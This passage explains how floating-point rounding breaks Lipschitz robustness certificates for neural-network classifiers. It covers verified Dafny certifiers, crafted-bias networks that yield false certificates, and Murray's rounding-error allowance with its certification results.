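Rounding can also affect certifiers on networks with ordinary weights. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the radius that a certifier had computed. They succeeded in more than half of their attempts on random linear classifiers and in up to 15% on an MNIST neural network. For these figures, they measured the size of each change to the input in floating-point arithmetic. When they instead required a guaranteed upper bound on that size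 to fall within the radius, they succeeded less often but still found some adversarial examples.

Rounding error can grow with the number of input features and operations, so subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius does not fix the certificates. Jin and colleagues show that attacks can still succeed after a subtraction of 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up.

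### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny and proved that it has none of these faults. The programmer states what each procedure requires and guarantees, and Dafny checks that the guarantee holds for every permitted input. Dafny's real numbers compile to exact fractions with as many digits as needed, so ordinary arithmetic on them does not round.

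The proof connects the weights to the final answer by showing that Gram iteration never returns less than a layer's norm, that the procedure for K_ij turns those norms into valid margin constants, and that the check certifies an output only if the prediction is stable. A mistake like the one with tied scores would make the last part of the proof fail.

Square roots need special care because most of them are not fractions. The certifier uses Heron's method, which approximates √x by repeatedly replacing a positive number r with

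(r + x/r)/2.

This average is never below √x, so the certifier can stop at any iteration and still have an upper bound. For √2, starting from 2, the method gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422.

The certifier stops when r changes by no more than 10⁻¹¹, which makes its bounds loose for extremely small numbers. For the network with weights of about ±10⁻³⁸, the true K is 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but the certifier returns 7.28 × 10⁻¹², or 2⁻³⁷. Heron's method stops at this value because it starts from 1 and roughly halves r each time. The bound is far too large but still safe, unlike the GloRo program's value of zero.

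Tobler and colleagues take a few standard facts as axioms instead of proving them in Dafny, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two matrix-norm facts that Gram iteration depends on. Their proof covers dense ReLU networks without biases. It also assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers, which deployed networks do not.

### Why a larger K cannot absorb the network's rounding

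Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's robustness claims. A complete verifier is meant to decide each case exactly, so it leaves no margin for rounding error. A Lipschitz certifier usually requires a larger margin than necessary, and the excess might cover the rounding error.

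The excess cannot guarantee this, because a network run in floating point is not a Lipschitz function. Rounding to the nearest whole number shows why. It sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1, so a change of 0.002 in the input produces a change of 1 in the output, a ratio of 500. For 0.49999 and 0.50001 the ratio is 50,000, and it grows without limit as the inputs get closer. (Float32 inputs cannot be arbitrarily close, so a largest ratio does exist for them, but it would be much too large to certify anything useful.)

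The same problem appears in the certificate's condition. The required margin εK shrinks to zero with ε, but the rounding error does not, so it can exceed εK at a small enough radius for any ordinary value of K.

Murray looked for such cases in the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified. The search started from a test image, used an attack to cross the decision boundary and then narrowed in on it. In all three networks, it found certified inputs for which a point within the certified radius received a different prediction. Murray stopped after finding 30 per network. The radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but they depend on the precision of the arithmetic. They were about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ in float16, which keeps 11 significant binary digits, and below 10⁻¹⁴ in float64.

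Murray then tested ordinary images at the networks' standard radii, which lie between 0.141 and 0.3. For each certified test image, an attack searched within the radius for another image with ordinary 8-bit pixel values and a different prediction, and found none. Attacks can miss examples, but the result makes sense because the rounding errors in these networks are tiny. To break one of these certificates, they would have to exceed both the margin left over after the check and the excess in εK.

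### Weights chosen to make rounding errors large

The rounding errors need not be tiny if someone else chooses the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then set the output layer's biases to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic this changes the scores very little, and biases never affect K.

The change loses information in float32. Neighboring float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a hidden value of 0.3 plus the bias becomes 1,000,000.3125. The output layer adds more rounding errors when it multiplies and sums these large numbers. Subtracting the bias at the end restores the small scores but leaves the errors, which are about a million times larger than before the change.

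The altered network still looks normal. Its accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the real-arithmetic certifier certifies 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found false certificates for 24 of them at the standard radius. Similar changes to the other networks, with biases of three and four million, produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. The true numbers may be higher, since the attack can miss some.

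The Dafny proof does not strictly cover these networks, because they have biases. But the certificates would still be correct if the networks ran in real arithmetic, so the false certificates come from rounding.

### Subtracting the rounding error from the margin

Murray's repair keeps the real-arithmetic K and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let m̂(x) be the margin of the predicted class over a competitor at x, computed from the floating-point scores. Let E₀ bound its rounding error at x, and let E_ε bound the same error at every input within ε of x. The new check requires

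m̂(x) − εK − E₀ − E_ε > 0

for every competing class.

The proof adds two steps to the original one. The true margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E₀. Moving to a nearby input x′ lowers the true margin by at most εK, and the computed margin at x′ is below the true one by at most E_ε. The computed margin at x′ is therefore at least m̂(x) − E₀ − εK − E_ε. If this bound is positive, the prediction at x′ is the same as at x.

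In the toy network from the first section, the margin at (1, 0) is 0.29 and εK is 0.27 for ε = 0.09, so the new check passes if the two rounding allowances total less than 0.02.

To find the allowances, the certifier works through the network one layer at a time. If D is a bound on the error that enters a layer, then

αD + β

is a bound on the error that leaves it. The factor α is slightly larger than the layer's norm, because the layer stretches earlier errors along with everything else. The term β covers the new rounding errors. It grows with the number of products that each neuron adds up and with the size of the numbers involved. The certifier bounds that size from the length of the input, the layer norms and the biases. It also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

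Biases of a million make β so large that the new check certifies no predictions on the altered networks at the standard radii. The check also rejects every false certificate that Murray found on the original networks.

### Tracking the error in Gram iteration

The certifier must also account for rounding error in its own bounds. Exact fractions are slow, so Murray uses float64 for the large matrix products in Gram iteration and tracks the resulting error.

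At each iteration the program computes AᵀA in float64, divides it by a number c that is at least its Frobenius norm, and rounds the result back to float64. It then calculates δ, an upper bound on the error from the product and the rounding together. After the last iteration it takes s, an upper bound on the final matrix's Frobenius norm, and works backwards through the iterations, replacing s each time with an upper bound on

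√(c(s + δ)).

Adding δ before the square root ensures that the result cannot fall below the true norm.

For diag(3, 2), one iteration gives diag(9, 4), so c is about 9.849. Dividing by c gives a matrix with Frobenius norm 1, and the bound is √(9.849(1 + δ)). Without the error term, the bound is 3.138, as in plain Gram iteration. If δ were 10⁻¹², the bound would rise by about one part in two trillion.

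### How many certificates the allowance costs

The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray certified for float32 networks. The last column uses measurements from a second run of each network in float64.

| Test set | ε | Rounding in the network ignored | Rounding allowance | Allowance with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
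| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS-1024 | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

CIFAR-10 loses more than half of its certificates, while EMNIST-ByClass loses only 1.16 percentage points, even though the two networks have the same hidden layers. The difference comes mainly from the inputs. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the margin the original check requires grows with ε. The CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times as long as ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. As a result, the average rounding allowance is 1.09 times the average εK on CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 times on EMNIST-ByClass.

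On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons also raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 points. With measurements, the loss stayed at or below 1.4 points.

The measurements help because the worst-case allowance assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. The float64 run measures how large the values are at x and how far the float32 values are from the much more accurate float64 values. The certifier adds the float64 run's own small error bound and, to cover nearby inputs, allows for how far the values can move within the ball. On CIFAR-10 this recovers about half of the lost certificates.

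Murray intends the measurements for tests before deployment, since they require a float64 run for every input. A system that can run the float64 network on each new input could use that network for its predictions. In float64 the rounding allowance is so small that the check certified exactly the same inputs as the real-arithmetic one.

Predictions are much harder to certify at lower precision. In float16, the check certified none on any network. This matters for large models such as LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues trained in bfloat16. That format has only eight significant binary digits, so Murray's certifier would reject any network with a layer of 256 or more inputs. Many processors multiply low-precision numbers but add the products in float32, which should allow a tighter bound. Murray leaves this to future work.

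Verifiers that track every neuron can lose even more verified robust accuracy (VRA) than the Lipschitz check when they allow for rounding. With Murray's partial allowance for float32 rounding, GPUPoly's VRA on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, while the Lipschitz check's VRA fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, or to 27.5% with measurements. GPUPoly adds an allowance at every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up from layer to layer.

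### Ordinary and untrusted models

Rounding in the network is a small practical risk for a float32 network that its user trained normally. None of the 2,722 CIFAR-10 certificates that the rounding allowance removes is known to be false. A valid bound on K matters more, because the coding error in the GloRo program can make K far too small. A user who needs a proof for the deployed network still needs the allowance, since failed attacks do not prove that a certificate is true.

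For a model from an untrusted source, a high VRA from the GloRo program is not evidence of robustness, and even the Dafny certifier can issue false certificates at standard radii. Running the network in float64 would not be enough, because an attacker could use larger biases. The check with the rounding allowance prevents these false certificates, with little drawback on most of the networks in the table.

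That check still depends on how the network runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behavior changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic. In float32, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but gives 1 if the subtraction is done before adding the 1. An attacker can use this difference to make a network misbehave only on certain hardware. None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested detected such networks.

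Murray's error bound holds for any order in which a layer adds its products, so it should cover switches that depend only on that order. It does not cover a network certified for float32 but run in float16, or hardware that breaks the standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, for instance, replaces extremely small float32 results with zero. Murray extends the theory to this case with slightly larger allowances, but has not yet checked the extension by machine.

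Murray proved the main theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny certifier's results on the three image networks, but the rounding allowance has only been carefully audited. Murray's certifier accounts for rounding in the network, which the verified Dafny certifier ignores, but it could still contain a coding error like those in the GloRo program.
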